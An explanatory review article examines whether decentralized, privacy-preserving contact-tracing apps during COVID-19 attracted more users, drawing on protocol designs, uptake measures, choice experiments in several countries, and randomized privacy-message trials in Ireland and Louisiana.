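# Did privacy-preserving design increase the adoption of contact-tracing apps?

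## How contact-tracing apps worked and why privacy was expected to raise uptake

Contact tracing means finding people who were recently near an infected person and asking them to stay home before they infect others. Health workers have long done this by interview, but interviews were too slow for COVID-19. About half of all transmissions came from people who had no symptoms at the time, so contacts had often passed the virus on before anyone called them. In March 2020 the Oxford epidemiologist Christophe Fraser and his team proposed a phone app to warn contacts faster, and groups in Singapore, Germany and the United States were working on the same idea. Fraser (2025), in *Witness Statement of Professor Christophe Fraser*, described the plan to the UK's official Covid inquiry. Each phone would record the phones that came near it, and when one owner tested positive, the others would get a warning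 at once.

A year later, about 50 such apps were in use worldwide, 22 of them in the European Union, according to *Digital contact tracing apps*, a review by AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that studies automated systems. Installing one was voluntary in Europe, so governments had to persuade people to do it. In the spring of 2020, many experts believed that strong privacy protection would convince them.

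### One bus ride, two designs

Suppose two strangers, Anna and Ben, both have the national app and sit next to each other on a bus for twenty minutes. Each phone sends out a short code by Bluetooth Low Energy, a low-power radio link. Each phone also stores the codes it picks up and their signal strength, which gives a rough idea of distance. The codes look random and change about every fifteen minutes, which stops someone with a Bluetooth receiver from following one phone around town. Two days later, Anna tests positive.

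In a centralized design, a health authority's server holds or computes who met whom and determines whom to warn. *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020) describes how the main systems of this kind worked. The server gives every phone a permanent pseudonym and derives the phone's changing codes from it. When Anna tests positive and agrees to share her data, her phone uploads the codes it received from nearby phones, including Ben's. The server matches Ben's code to his pseudonym, estimates the risk from the length and closeness of the contact, and sends him a warning. In some versions, Ben's phone periodically checks with the server whether he is at risk.

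Every infected user's upload adds a list of contacts, and the operator of such a server can join these lists into a map of who has spent time with whom, which computer scientists call a social graph. The map shows pseudonyms, but Troncoso and colleagues point out that such graphs are easy to match with other data that include names. Anyone who obtains the server's keys, such as the police, can also link a code recorded on the street to a particular user, even one who was never ill. Ben learns little more than that he is at risk, because the system hides when and how often he met the infected person.

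A decentralized design leaves each phone to keep its own contact record and check it against the codes of infected users. Anna's phone makes up its own codes. In the simplest protocol of Troncoso and colleagues it starts from a random secret number, the seed, and computes a new one each day:

$$SK_t = H(SK_{t-1})$$

Here $SK_t$ is the seed for day $t$ and $H$ is a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. The phone generates each day's codes from that day's seed, 96 of them if the code changes every 15 minutes. When Anna tests positive, the health authority authorises an upload, and her phone sends the server the seed for the first day on which she was contagious. Her phone then replaces the old seed with a new random one, so that nobody can recognise her later codes. The server passes the uploaded seed on to every phone in the system. Ben's phone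 uses it to recompute the codes Anna's phone sent, finds a match in its own record from the bus, estimates the risk and warns him.

The server operator now holds the seeds of infected users but no information about whom they met. The health authority learns about Ben only if he calls. But other users can learn more. With enough technical skill, Ben can run modified software that records the time and place of every code, and he will then learn from a match that the woman on the bus was infected. Someone with receivers spread over a district could follow Anna's movements during her contagious days. Serge Vaudenay, a cryptographer in Lausanne, argued on such grounds that decentralization opens new attacks on privacy, and *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020), a survey of the early protocols, concluded that this protocol exposed too much about infected people to the public. Later versions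 reduced the exposure by making the codes harder to link. The Exposure Notification system, the decentralized Bluetooth tool that Apple and Google built into their phone software in May 2020, uses a separate seed for each day.

Users of centralized apps must trust the state with a partial map of their meetings, while infected users of decentralized apps must trust that nobody nearby is determined enough to identify them. Most privacy experts thought the first risk was far worse, because one institution could exploit it on a national scale.

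An app that records GPS positions shows where people have been as well as whom they were near, and if those positions go to a central database, the authority can reconstruct people's movements. GPS is also less suited to detecting close contacts, because most European apps flagged a contact within about two metres for 15 minutes, and a GPS position is often off by more than two metres. The European Commission's *Guidance on Apps supporting the fight against COVID 19 pandemic* (2020) advised against using location data, on the ground that tracing contacts does not require following anyone's movements.

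Users can barely see the difference between the two Bluetooth designs. Under either one, the contact record stays on the phone until its owner reports an infection. The first British app was centralized, yet NHSX, the health service's technology unit, could truthfully tell the public in its announcement, *Digital contact tracing* (2020), that an anonymous log would stay on their phones. The architecture could affect a user's decision to install only if the user had heard about it and believed what they heard.

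### The claim of 2020 and the case against it

Troncoso and colleagues belonged to DP-3T, a group of European academics who had left a larger consortium over its preference for a central server. Their white paper gives two reasons for decentralization. The first, legal and moral, is that European data protection law requires a system to process no more personal data than its purpose needs. The second is a prediction, for which they cited no data, that only apps with privacy built into the design were likely to win wide acceptance.

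The prediction spread quickly in April 2020. The European Commission's guidance of 17 April called trust a prerequisite for uptake of the apps and judged decentralized storage to be more in line with the principle of collecting as little data as possible. The *Joint Statement on Contact Tracing* (2020), an open letter published two days later, warned that a system open to surveillance would "catastrophically hamper trust" and so keep uptake too low to matter. More than 300 researchers from over 25 countries signed it, according to Macquarie University's *Contract tracing joint statement*. *Digital Contact Tracing Against COVID-19 in Europe* (Blasimme, Ferretti and Vayena, 2021) describes the same reasoning in the technical toolbox that EU health authorities agreed on that month, which recommended decentralized protocols partly because they would make citizens more willing to download the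 apps.

Privacy-preserving design raises uptake only if people worry about surveillance enough to refuse an app over it, know which design their country chose, and believe that design removes the danger. If any of these conditions fails, a government can fully satisfy the legal argument for decentralization without gaining users.

Some epidemiologists thought the loss of central data would lead to more deaths. David Bonsall and Michelle Kendall, of Fraser's team, made this case on 8 May 2020 in a post now on the same page as the Pathogen Dynamics Group's *Daily lateral flow testing of COVID-19 contacts* (2021). They argued that a central server could weigh the distance, length and timing of each contact, so that fewer people were sent home unnecessarily. Its operators could check how well the warnings worked and adjust them during the epidemic. The server could also send a provisional warning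 as soon as someone reported symptoms, then confirm or cancel it after the test. They considered this last point very important because test results took two to three days, and by then most of an infected person's transmissions had already happened.

Troncoso and colleagues replied that an epidemic was the wrong time to combine an untried technology with new research aims, and that Bluetooth records cannot show who infected whom anyway. France kept a central server for different reasons. Its government held that public health was a task for the state alone and should not depend on foreign companies. It also objected that Apple and Google's system sent data about infected people, though encrypted, to other users' phones.

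Bonsall and Kendall also predicted that accuracy would affect uptake, because it would build trust and users would remove an app that kept sending them into quarantine by mistake. They thought that people in some countries might care more about whether the app worked than about whether it was truly private. The dispute was therefore partly about whether accuracy or privacy would attract more users, and neither side had yet observed people's choices. Most of Europe still chose decentralized apps. By 2021, Blasimme and colleagues counted 19 EU countries with a national app, of which only France and Hungary used a centralized one. Privacy was only part of the reason, because Apple and Google controlled how well any tracing app could run on their phones.

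### What counts as using an app

Comparisons of adoption between countries depend on what each country counts. Downloads are the easiest figure to get, but they overstate adoption the most, because the total rises when someone installs the app on a new phone and doesn't fall when someone deletes it. Where each phone signs up with a server, the operator can count registrations, but these don't fall when someone deletes the app either. Active use means keeping the app installed and working with Bluetooth on.

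The number of downloads can differ considerably from the number of active users. For the app for England and Wales, AlgorithmWatch put downloads at 36% of the population in 2021. Fraser gives an average of 25.3% for active users over the app's first year, ranging from 15.8% in the tenth of local areas with the lowest use to 35.3% in the tenth with the highest. Reported rates also vary because some governments divide by the number of adults or smartphone owners instead of the whole population, which gives a higher percentage for the same app.

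Active users help tracing only if they report their infections, so another measure is the share of positive tests entered in the app. This measure can reverse countries' ranking by downloads. Ireland had the highest download rate in AlgorithmWatch's comparison, at 49%, but Stephen Farrell and Doug Leith of Trinity College Dublin found that only about 25% of the expected number of infected users uploaded their codes over six months, and about 15% in the later months. In England and Wales, users usually entered more than a third of all positive tests, and for a long period more than half.

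Privacy protection made such figures scarce. Operators who cannot see contacts cannot easily tell whether the system works, and Fraser told the inquiry that, as a side effect, most countries' apps were never properly evaluated. Much of the evidence on uptake therefore consists of download counts, which are the weakest measure of use.

### Coverage, and the 60% that nobody required

A warning can pass between two people only if both have the app. If a share $p$ of the population uses it and people mix at random, the chance that both parties to an encounter carry it is

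$$p \times p = p^2$$

If 30% of people use the app, both people have it in 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of encounters. At 60% use, the share is 36%. Doubling the number of users quadruples the coverage, which is why governments were so concerned with uptake.

People do not mix at random, though, and this usually raises coverage, the share of contacts in which both people have the app. Suppose 50% of people in one half of the population use the app and 10% in the other half do, for an average of 30%. If the two halves never met, coverage would be 25% in the first and 1% in the second, or 13% overall, compared with 9% under random mixing. People who install an app probably spend more time with others who have it.

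Infected users may not report, Bluetooth may miss a contact, and people who receive a warning may ignore it, all of which reduce an app's effect. According to Masel (2023), contact tracing reduces transmission by the share of infections that health services identify multiplied by the share of contacts who are traced in time and stay home. A rough calculation of how many contacts the apps reached shows why download figures can mislead. In Ireland, even if every download were an active user, about 12% of people who tested positive would have uploaded their codes (49% × 25%), and 49% of their contacts would have had the app, so the system would have reached about 6% of contacts. In England and Wales, between a third and a half of positive tests reached the app and about 25% of contacts had it, so it probably reached a larger share of contacts, between 8% and 13%, despite far fewer downloads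 per head.

These percentages look small, and in 2020 many commentators concluded that an app was useless unless 60% of the population had it. MIT Technology Review's *No, coronavirus apps don't need 60% adoption to be effective* (2020) traced the figure to a study that Fraser's team had released in April. Many health authorities had made 60% their target, but no country had reached it, and critics took that as proof of failure.

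The Oxford team simulated whether an app could control the epidemic almost by itself after a lockdown. In the model, an app that sent early warnings based on symptoms could do so if 80% of smartphone owners, or 56% of the population, used it. The national app for England and Wales never had this function. The team's chart was headed "The app reduces cases and deaths at all levels of uptake", directly above the line about 56%. To correct the record, Linux Foundation Public Health (2020) cited a later simulation for Washington State, in which use by 15% of the population cut infections by about 8% and deaths by about 6%.

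This surprised Fraser too. He told the magazine that an app used by 10% of people had seemed likely to cover only 1% of contacts, but the simulated benefits were much larger than his team had assumed (reproduced in jmason.ie, *Links for 2020-06-06*, 2020). This is partly because small reductions compound. If each infected person passes on 2% fewer infections, there are about 18% fewer new cases after ten rounds of transmission, since 0.98 to the tenth power is about 0.82.

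Estimates from real use support the same conclusion, but they are less certain. Fraser's team compared neighbouring areas of England and Wales that had similar epidemics but different levels of app use, and checked the result against a model. They estimated that the app prevented between 4,200 and 8,700 deaths in its first three months, and that each extra percentage point of users cut cases by 0.8% to 2.3%. Areas with more app users may also have had more careful residents, and the matching can reduce this bias but not rule it out. The computer scientist Florian Gallwitz objected to the team's estimate that about 6% of the people the app warned were infected. The British system could not record the actual share, and Danish records showed that 0.9% tested positive after a warning. The size of the benefit is disputed, but uptake did not have to reach 60% for the app to help, and gaining or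 losing a few percentage points made a difference.

### Saying and doing

Evidence on whether privacy raised uptake comes from stated preferences, which are what people say they would choose, and revealed preferences, which are what their actual choices show. In March 2020, 74% of 1,055 British respondents told an Oxford team that they would definitely or probably install a tracing app, roughly three times the share who later used one in England and Wales. The team cautioned that it could only ask about a hypothetical app.

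People say they care about their personal data and then give it away readily, a pattern researchers call the privacy paradox. In *The Privacy Paradox* (2007), Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne asked students how willing they would be to give a company various facts about themselves. Some weeks later, someone posing as a market researcher asked the same students for those facts, and they handed over considerably more than they had said they would. If people treat apps the same way, surveys will overstate how many users a private design attracts.

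The legal scholar Daniel Solove rejects that reading in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021). He argues that attitudes to privacy are general, while each disclosure is a decision about one particular risk, so someone can value privacy highly and still reasonably judge that a particular person's request will do no harm. This objection is strong against studies that compare broad opinions with single acts, but weaker against Norberg and her colleagues, who asked about the same facts both times. Their samples were small, though, and it is harder to refuse a polite researcher in the room than a questionnaire.

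Installations are also imperfect evidence of how much people value a decentralized design, because an installation shows nothing about that preference if the person did not know the app was decentralized.

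## Choice experiments: which app designs people said they would install

A survey can avoid this problem because researchers can tell people which design they would be installing. In a choice experiment, people pick between products with several randomly varied features, so they have to give up some of one thing to get more of another. This is more informative than asking people whether they value privacy, since most will say yes when they don't have to give anything up. In 2020, researchers ran choice experiments on tracing apps in Britain, the United States, Germany and the Netherlands, and reached opposite conclusions about which design people wanted.

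### How choices become weights

In a hypothetical choice experiment, researchers describe apps that store contacts either on a central server or on the phone, and that pay the user either nothing or €10. They combine these features at random, show each respondent several pairs of apps, and ask which app in each pair, if either, the respondent would install. Because the rewards are random, the phone-storage apps pay the same on average as the server apps. If people choose the phone-storage apps more often, storage is the reason.

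Software then looks for the scores that best reproduce everyone's choices. Suppose phone storage gets 0.3 and server storage 0, the €10 reward gets 0.6 and no reward 0, and installing nothing gets 0.5. The value $V$ of an app is the sum of its scores, and the chance that someone picks app A over app B is

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{V_A}}{e^{V_A}+e^{V_B}}$$

A phone-storage app with no reward has a value of 0.3 and a server app with the €10 reward has a value of 0.6, so 57% of people would choose the server app over the phone-storage app. If option B is installing nothing, the same formula predicts that 38% of people would install a server app with no reward and 45% would install a phone-storage app with no reward. In this imaginary country, storing data on phones instead of a server raises predicted uptake by seven percentage points.

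Many researchers report a "relative importance" for each feature instead. They divide the gap between a feature's best and worst scores by the sum of all the gaps. Storage has a gap of 0.3 out of a total of 0.9, so its importance is 33%. If the researchers had also offered €100, and this had scored 2.7, the importance of storage would drop to 10% (0.3 out of 3.0). People would value storage as much as before, and it would still add seven points to the uptake of an unpaid app. Importance scores therefore depend heavily on the extremes the researchers included, so comparing them between studies is risky.

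Some researchers show each person one app with randomly chosen features and compare average ratings across designs. This needs more respondents, but it is closer to the real decision, since a country usually offers one app that people can choose whether to install.

### Britain: the name on the database

Horvath, Banducci and James (2020), in *Citizens’ Attitudes to Contact Tracing Apps*, surveyed 1,504 people in the UK in May 2020, while the first British app, which was centralized, was on trial on the Isle of Wight. Each respondent made five choices between two apps. Each app stored its data on the phone, in a central National Health Service (NHS) database or in a central government database. Respondents chose apps with an NHS database in 56% of the comparisons that included one, compared with 48% for phone storage and 46% for a government database.

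The NHS and government databases had the same design, so the ten-point gap between them comes from the name. The gap between phone storage and the government database was small enough to be chance. Horvath and colleagues also asked respondents to rate their trust in the NHS from 0 to 10. The NHS database's advantage over phone storage shrank as trust fell, and they estimated that it disappeared at a rating of about 5. Respondents who gave lower ratings did not clearly favour either option. Similarly, respondents who thought the government was handling the epidemic very well leaned towards its database over storage on their own phones.

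Respondents did care about some kinds of privacy. When they compared two centralized apps, the odds of choosing one that deleted its data once tests or a vaccine were widely available were about 1.7 times the odds of choosing one that kept the data indefinitely. This effect was slightly larger than that of replacing the government with the NHS. But respondents showed no significant preference for apps that left out location data.

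Before participants made their choices, Horvath and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group a short text about data breaches becoming more common, with examples such as the theft of personal data. The text did not significantly change which storage people chose. The researchers suggest that trust in the NHS and the sense of crisis outweighed worry about breaches. However, the text was general and did not mention the app's own server, so some readers may not have connected the breaches to the app.

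The comparison between phone and server storage is also confounded, because the phone-storage app alerted its user directly, while the centralized apps informed a human contact tracer. In a companion survey of 809 people, most wanted a mixture of human and digital tracing, so some respondents may have chosen the NHS database because it involved a human tracer. That can't explain why the government database, which also involved one, was so much less popular than the NHS database.

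A month earlier, Wiertz, Banerjee and colleagues (2020) had run a larger experiment, *Predicted Adoption Rates of Contact Tracing App Configurations*, with 2,061 people and ten app features. The most important feature was who was responsible for the app. Respondents wanted the NHS in charge, accepted an independent body, and disliked having the government or private technology firms in charge.

### The United States: three surveys, three answers

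Li, King and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Is Not Risk-Free*, recruited 208 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks. They compared six apps in every possible pair, then rated how willing they were to install each one. The odds that someone would agree to install a centralized app were 1.94 times the odds for a decentralized one. The most popular app, which 55% were willing to install, was centralized and also published the public places infected people had visited. Only 29% would install a decentralized app without location data, the version closest to what most of Europe adopted.

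This may be because participants rated themselves more comfortable with health authorities knowing who they were than with "tech-savvy users" working it out. The sample was small, and the researchers told participants that such users might identify infected people but not how much effort this would take. They also left data breaches, the obvious danger of a central server, out of the survey.

A quarter of the participants disliked nearly all six apps, and this group worried most about privacy. They leaned towards the decentralized versions but mostly wanted no app at all. If that holds more widely, the people a private design is meant to attract are also the hardest to persuade to install an app.

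In June 2020, Zhang, Kreps and colleagues got the opposite result in *Americans’ perceptions of privacy and surveillance in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020). They had 1,883 smartphone owners each read a short news article about one hypothetical app and rate from 0 to 100 how likely they were to download it. Decentralized storage raised the rating by 5.4 points. If a rating of at least 60 counts as a likely download, 44% would have downloaded the decentralized version and 39% the centralized one. None of the other five features had a significant effect, including the developer, the expiry date and whether the app tracked people by GPS. The GPS result is odd, because people who wanted more privacy should have minded an app that followed their movements.

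*What Makes People Install a COVID-19 Contact-Tracing App?* (Li, Cobb and colleagues, 2020), the largest of the three surveys, showed each of 1,963 Americans one of 144 app descriptions in November 2020. Participants had to answer a quiz about the description correctly before they could continue. The share who at least somewhat agreed that they would install the app was 58.4% for a decentralized architecture, 60.1% for a centralized one with anonymous codes, and 58.4% for a centralized one with real identities. The architecture had no significant effect.

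The study compared the effects of the app's design and people's individual characteristics using $f^2$, which is the variation in answers that a group of factors explains divided by the variation left unexplained. By convention, 0.02 is a small effect and 0.35 a large one. All the design features together scored 0.006, and individual characteristics scored 0.475. Design therefore explained less than 1% of the variation in people's willingness to install the app, while individual characteristics explained about a third.

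Fear of the virus and willingness to help others were among the strongest of these individual differences. On a seven-point scale of willingness to install, someone with the greatest fear of COVID-19 is predicted to score about 2.7 points higher than someone with the least. The gap is about 1.7 points for willingness to help others. People with the most general concern about privacy are predicted to score about 0.7 points lower than those with the least. These are correlations between answers in the same survey, so people who were keen on fighting the epidemic may simply have rated everything connected with it highly.

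The $f^2$ comparison can also mislead. A small effect of design might still be worth having, because a government can choose its app's design but not how frightened or generous its citizens are. The direct estimate is more useful here, and it is close to zero. Compared with a decentralized app, the anonymous centralized one changed willingness by between −0.25 and +0.11 points on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval). The effect Zhang and colleagues measured would be roughly −0.32 on that scale. The conversion is crude, but an effect that large would be hard to reconcile with the November data.

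### Testing the explanations

| Study | How people saw the apps | What they read about the designs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvath and colleagues, UK | In pairs | Phone storage with a direct alert, or a named operator's database with a human tracer | NHS database ahead; phone and government database level |
| Li, King and colleagues, US | In pairs, then all six together | Skilled users might identify the infected; authorities know who everyone is; nothing on data breaches | Centralized ahead |
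| Zhang and colleagues, US | One app each | Data "better protected" on phones, "less protected" on a server that health authorities can analyse | Decentralized ahead by 5.4 points |
| Li, Cobb and colleagues, US | One app each, with a quiz | What the app does and where tracing happens; risks shown only to randomly chosen groups | No significant difference |

Trust in the operator explains the British results well, since the most and least popular databases differed only in the operator's name, but it doesn't explain why the American studies disagreed. Zhang and colleagues offered apps from Apple and Google, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, state governments and universities, and Li, Cobb and colleagues used a similar list. Neither team found a significant effect of the provider. Horvath and colleagues warned that the NHS had an unusual standing with the public and that their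 result might not carry over to other countries.

Differences in wording are a more likely explanation. Zhang and colleagues told readers which design protected their data better, so some of the 5.4 points may be a response to the word "better" rather than to the architecture. Li, King and colleagues described a weakness of decentralized designs but left out one that affects centralized designs more. Li, Cobb and colleagues criticised that survey for this imbalance, and when they described the designs more evenly, the preference disappeared.

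Mentioning a risk, however, seems to make people see an app as riskier without much reducing their willingness to install it. Li, Cobb and colleagues randomly assigned participants to read either no warning or a warning that hackers might steal the data, that the data might be kept and used for other purposes, or that exposed users might guess who had infected them. The share who thought the app threatened their security and privacy was 43% without a warning and between 54% and 63% with one. Only the warning about other uses significantly reduced willingness to install, from 60% to 55%. The data-breach text in Britain had no significant effect on people's choice of storage either.

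The warning that worked gives some support for decentralization, because a central server holds more data that someone could reuse. But this holds only if users themselves connect centralization with that risk. In the same experiment, participants who read about a centralized app were as willing to install it as the other participants.

It is harder to say how much misunderstanding affected these choices. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, respondents read an article about their app and then judged an average of 3.2 out of five statements about it correctly, when guessing would give 2.5. Nearly a third believed the app would send them the names of infected people, although the article said otherwise. An illustrated explanation from the BBC made no difference. In Britain, Wiertz and colleagues were surprised that respondents preferred apps that uploaded their location, and comments suggested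 that many thought a tracing app couldn't work without it. The preference for decentralized designs disappeared in the survey where researchers used a quiz to enforce understanding. It should have been strongest there if people failed to value those designs because they did not understand them.

### Privacy against money, accuracy and extra functions

Several teams studied how much privacy in general, not just an app's architecture, mattered relative to other factors. Frimpong and Helleringer (2021), in *Strategies to increase downloads of COVID–19 exposure notification apps*, asked 394 Americans to make ten choices, each between two apps or downloading neither. Price or reward accounted for more than half of the weight in their decisions, accuracy about a quarter, and privacy features less than a fifth. The predicted chance of a download was 46% for a free app and 64% for one that came with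 $100.

The prices ranged from a fee of $4.99 to a reward of $100, and as in the invented example, a range that wide raises the importance of money. Frimpong and Helleringer acknowledge that money might have counted for less if no version had cost anything. They also recruited from a panel of people who answer surveys in return for gifts, and such people are probably more interested than most in a reward. The finding that money weighed more than twice as much as privacy therefore holds for these amounts and these people.

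Accuracy mattered too. Kaptchuk, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *How good is good enough for COVID19 apps?*, gave people short descriptions of apps rather than choices between them. Between 70% and 80% of Americans said they would install an app that was perfectly private, perfectly accurate or both, compared with 50% to 60% in polls that specified neither. People responded similarly to perfect privacy and perfect accuracy. Among apps described as flawed, one that sometimes missed an exposure put off more people than one that sent false alarms or might leak data, although Bonsall and Kendall had worried mainly about false alarms.

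The debate over architecture rarely covered practical concerns such as battery drain, but Redmiles (2020), in *User Concerns & Tradeoffs in Technology-Facilitated Contact Tracing*, asked 1,000 Americans about them. When people explained in their own words why they were undecided or unwilling to install an app, 20% of the sample mentioned privacy or surveillance. Another 12% said they didn't use apps or worried about their battery, storage or data allowance. Asked directly, 66% said a noticeable battery drain would put them off, far more than had mentioned it unprompted, so the answers depended heavily on how the question was asked.

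*Towards Mass Adoption of Contact Tracing Apps* (Naous, Bonner and colleagues, 2020) analysed the preferences of 283 users and potential users of Germany's national app. On average, they preferred a decentralized architecture, a feature with an importance of 12% among the ten studied. The most important feature, at 19%, was how the app recorded exposures, and respondents preferred Bluetooth tracing to GPS. Germany had already launched its decentralized app after a long public argument, so part of the preference for decentralization may reflect approval of the existing app. About 59% of respondents belonged to two groups that wanted decentralized storage and little data sharing, but the other 41% preferred a centralized app with location tracking and every available extra.

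Naous and colleagues then simulated adding new functions to the German app while keeping its private design. The predicted share of respondents choosing the app was 57% with a symptom checklist, 56% with a map of infected areas, and 60% with both. It was 49% with a check-in service for restaurants and shops, and 39% with a diagnosis from the phone's sensors, which requires much more data. Useful functions attracted people unless they seemed too intrusive. The respondents were young and comfortable with technology, and nearly two-thirds thought the app should be compulsory, so the ranking of the functions is more believable than the percentages.

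In simulations by Wiertz and colleagues, a useful function could outweigh privacy. Their model predicted 51.1% uptake for the app they expected from the government. An app they called "Big Brother", which ignored privacy and civil liberties, got 54.6% because it came with testing for suspected cases. An app with NHS oversight, priority tests and privacy protections reached 73.5%. The most popular combination reached 77.6%, partly by uploading locations and storing data for longer. In this model, protecting privacy lowered uptake by about four points, and the big gains came from who ran the app and what users got from it.

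Other results cast doubt on whether any design could change uptake that much. Jonker, de Bekker-Grob and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps*, surveyed 900 Dutch people and predicted uptake of 59.3% for the worst possible app and 65.7% for the best, a difference of about six percentage points from all the features they varied.

### From answers to installs

All these percentages are too high as estimates of uptake. Wiertz and colleagues warned that theirs were ideal rates, because every respondent had read about the app and considered it. Their lowest figure was 51.1%, about twice the share of the population who later used the app in England and Wales, though that population includes children and people without a suitable phone. The experiment by Horvath and colleagues cannot provide an estimate of uptake, because respondents had to choose one of the two apps even if they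 would never install either.

Kaptchuk and colleagues defend surveys of this kind by arguing that intentions usually point in the same direction as behaviour, even when they overstate it. If people exaggerate equally about every app, the ranking of designs still holds. But they may not, because a survey makes respondents think about details such as data storage that they might never come across in an app store. The exaggeration may also be different for payments. In a German experiment, real payments raised installs by less than people's stated willingness had suggested.

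If Zhang and colleagues are right, decentralization adds 5.4 points among people who know about it. If one person in three knows which design the national app has, and the others are unaffected, the gain in the whole population is 1.8 points. On this reasoning, the surveys overstate how much a private design increases adoption.

The experiments could also understate the effect of privacy-preserving design, because they measure only people's reactions to a description of it. A real centralized app might lose users if newspapers attacked it, scientists signed open letters against it or opposition politicians called it a surveillance tool, including users who don't know what a central server does. The experiments also leave out the fact that real centralized and decentralized apps did not run equally well on every phone, because of Apple and Google's control over Bluetooth.

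## Randomized tests of privacy messages

Researchers in Ireland and Louisiana, which both had decentralized apps, tested privacy assurances, which are messages about how an app protects its users' data. They kept the app's design the same and changed only what people were told about it. Assigning the messages at random spreads keen and reluctant people about equally across the groups, so any difference beyond chance comes from the message.

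Two hypotheses about privacy messages predict opposite results. The reassurance hypothesis is that fear of surveillance keeps some people from using the app, so explaining its protections would make them more willing. The backfire hypothesis is that most people aren't thinking about surveillance until a message about data protection brings it to mind. In *Do you have COVID-19?*, Martínez, Parilli and colleagues (2021) compare this to research on crime, where mentioning crime could make people think about it even when the news was that it was falling. People may also infer from a promise of privacy that there is something to worry about, since otherwise the government wouldn't bother to reassure them.

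### Ireland: extra assurances inside the app

In early June 2020, a month before Ireland launched its national app, COVID Tracker, researchers funded by the Department of Health recruited smartphone owners through a polling company to try it. Julienne, Lavin and colleagues (2022) analyzed the answers of 1,209 people in *Behavioral pre-testing of COVID Tracker, Ireland’s contact-tracing app*.

Before installing anything, the participants read a short description that didn't mention privacy and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to download the real app. Of these participants, 62% chose 6 or 7. When the researchers asked for reasons, 19% mentioned privacy, including 73% of those who had chosen 1 or 2 and 3% of those who had chosen 6 or 7. Some of the people who gave low ratings may have disliked the app for other reasons and mentioned privacy because it was the easiest reason to write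 down.

The participants then tried to install a trial version, and 821 succeeded. Nearly all the others ran into technical problems, because installation took two steps. Only 3% of those who didn't install it said they were uncomfortable with installing it.

During app setup, about half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the developers' standard privacy text. According to this text, the only personal data the app collected were the phone's IP address, which identifies its internet connection, and the owner's phone number if they chose to give it. The other half saw the same text plus sentences in bold, in which the health service promised that the app would never reveal users' identities to other users, didn't collect GPS positions and would only ever use personal data to fight COVID-19.

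People who saw the extra assurances trusted the handling of their data more and worried less about privacy. Trust also rose among those who had brought up privacy themselves. Among participants who had turned contact tracing on, 84% of those who saw the standard text gave a phone number so that a health worker could call them after a warning, compared with 89% of those who saw the extra assurances. The share who turned contact tracing on, which matters more for uptake, was 91% with the standard text and 92% with the extra assurances, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

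The statistical evidence for these effects is thin. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. The Irish results only just fall below 5%, at 4.7% for trust, 2.9% for concern and 4% for giving a phone number. Giving a phone number was one of five things participants could agree to, and five independent tests would have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. A real effect is more plausible because the team predicted its direction before collecting the data, and because consent to each of the five was equal or higher with the extra assurances.

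The assurances made people feel that they understood the app's use of data better, but didn't improve their understanding. When asked which personal data the app used, 52% of the people with the standard text correctly picked the IP address, compared with 43% of those with the extra assurances, although both groups had seen the same sentence about it. Understanding was poor in both groups. Only three participants got all four questions completely right, and 315 got none completely right. Julienne and colleagues warned that simple techniques for reassuring users can mislead them, even unintentionally. Participants came to trust the app more without learning more about it, which casts some doubt on the idea that people reward a private design because they recognise it.

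The trial can't show whether assurances lead more people to install an app, because participants saw them only after installing it. The consent figures are also self-reported, because the researchers found anomalies in the app data they had planned to check them against. The Irish government used the finding in the final version, which more than a million people, in a country of 4.9 million, downloaded within 48 hours. The launch doesn't show what effect the wording had, because people would have downloaded the app before reaching the privacy screens, and everyone saw the same ones.

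### Louisiana: fourteen advertisements

In February 2021, Dooley, Turjeman and colleagues worked with the state of Louisiana to run 14 versions of an online advertisement for its app, CovidDefense (*Field Evidence of the Effects of Privacy, Data Transparency, and Pro-social Appeals*, 2022). All versions used the same picture, and their text began with an appeal either to the common good ("Reduce COVID infections") or to self-interest ("Get notified of COVID exposure"). Two versions contained only the appeal. The other twelve added one of three privacy lines, and six of those also included a statement that the app used information about whom the user had been near.

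Google showed each version about 500,000 times, for a total of 7,010,271 displays. People clicked 28,026 times, about once in 250 displays, and a click took them to the state's download page.

Dooley and colleagues report the effect of each line as an odds ratio. If the chance of a click is $p$, the odds of a click are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

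The odds ratio is the odds of a click with the line divided by the odds without it. A ratio of 1 means the line made no difference, and a ratio below 1 means it made clicks less likely. Clicks were so rare that $1-p$ is almost exactly 1, so the odds ratio is practically the ratio of the two click rates. The researchers estimate that the advertisement with only the common-good appeal got roughly 42 clicks per 10,000 displays, and an odds ratio of 1.20 raises that to about 51. This approximation fails for common events. If half of a group says yes, an odds ratio of 1.20 raises the share to 55%, whereas the approximation would give 60%.

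| Line added to the advertisement | Odds ratio with the common-good appeal | Odds ratio with the self-interest appeal |
|---|---|---|
| "without harming your privacy" | 1.11 | 0.95 (could be chance) |
| "You control the data you share" | 1.12 | 1.03 (could be chance) |
| "App data stays on your device" | 1.20 | 0.62 |
| Uses information about whom you have been near | 0.91 | 1.08 |

Only the third line describes a decentralized design, and it does so in plain language. If people want an app that keeps their data on the phone, this line should have had the highest click rate. It did with the common-good appeal, but it had the lowest with the self-interest appeal, where it cut clicks from about 37 to 23 per 10,000 displays. Averaged over both appeals, it lowered the odds of a click by 8%.

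Nobody knows why the same five or six words had such different effects. Dooley and colleagues suggest that people who think about helping their community also worry more about what it will learn about them, so a privacy line reassures them. They suggest that the same line can discourage people who are weighing what they themselves stand to gain or lose. Another possibility is that "Get notified of COVID exposure. App data stays on your device" sounds contradictory, because readers may wonder how an app can warn them if no data leave the phone. The drop was much larger among men, whose odds of clicking fell by 54%, than among women, whose odds fell by 17%.

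Appealing to the common good instead of self-interest increased clicks more than any privacy message did. The common-good advertisements averaged 46 clicks per 10,000 displays, compared with 34 for the self-interest advertisements.

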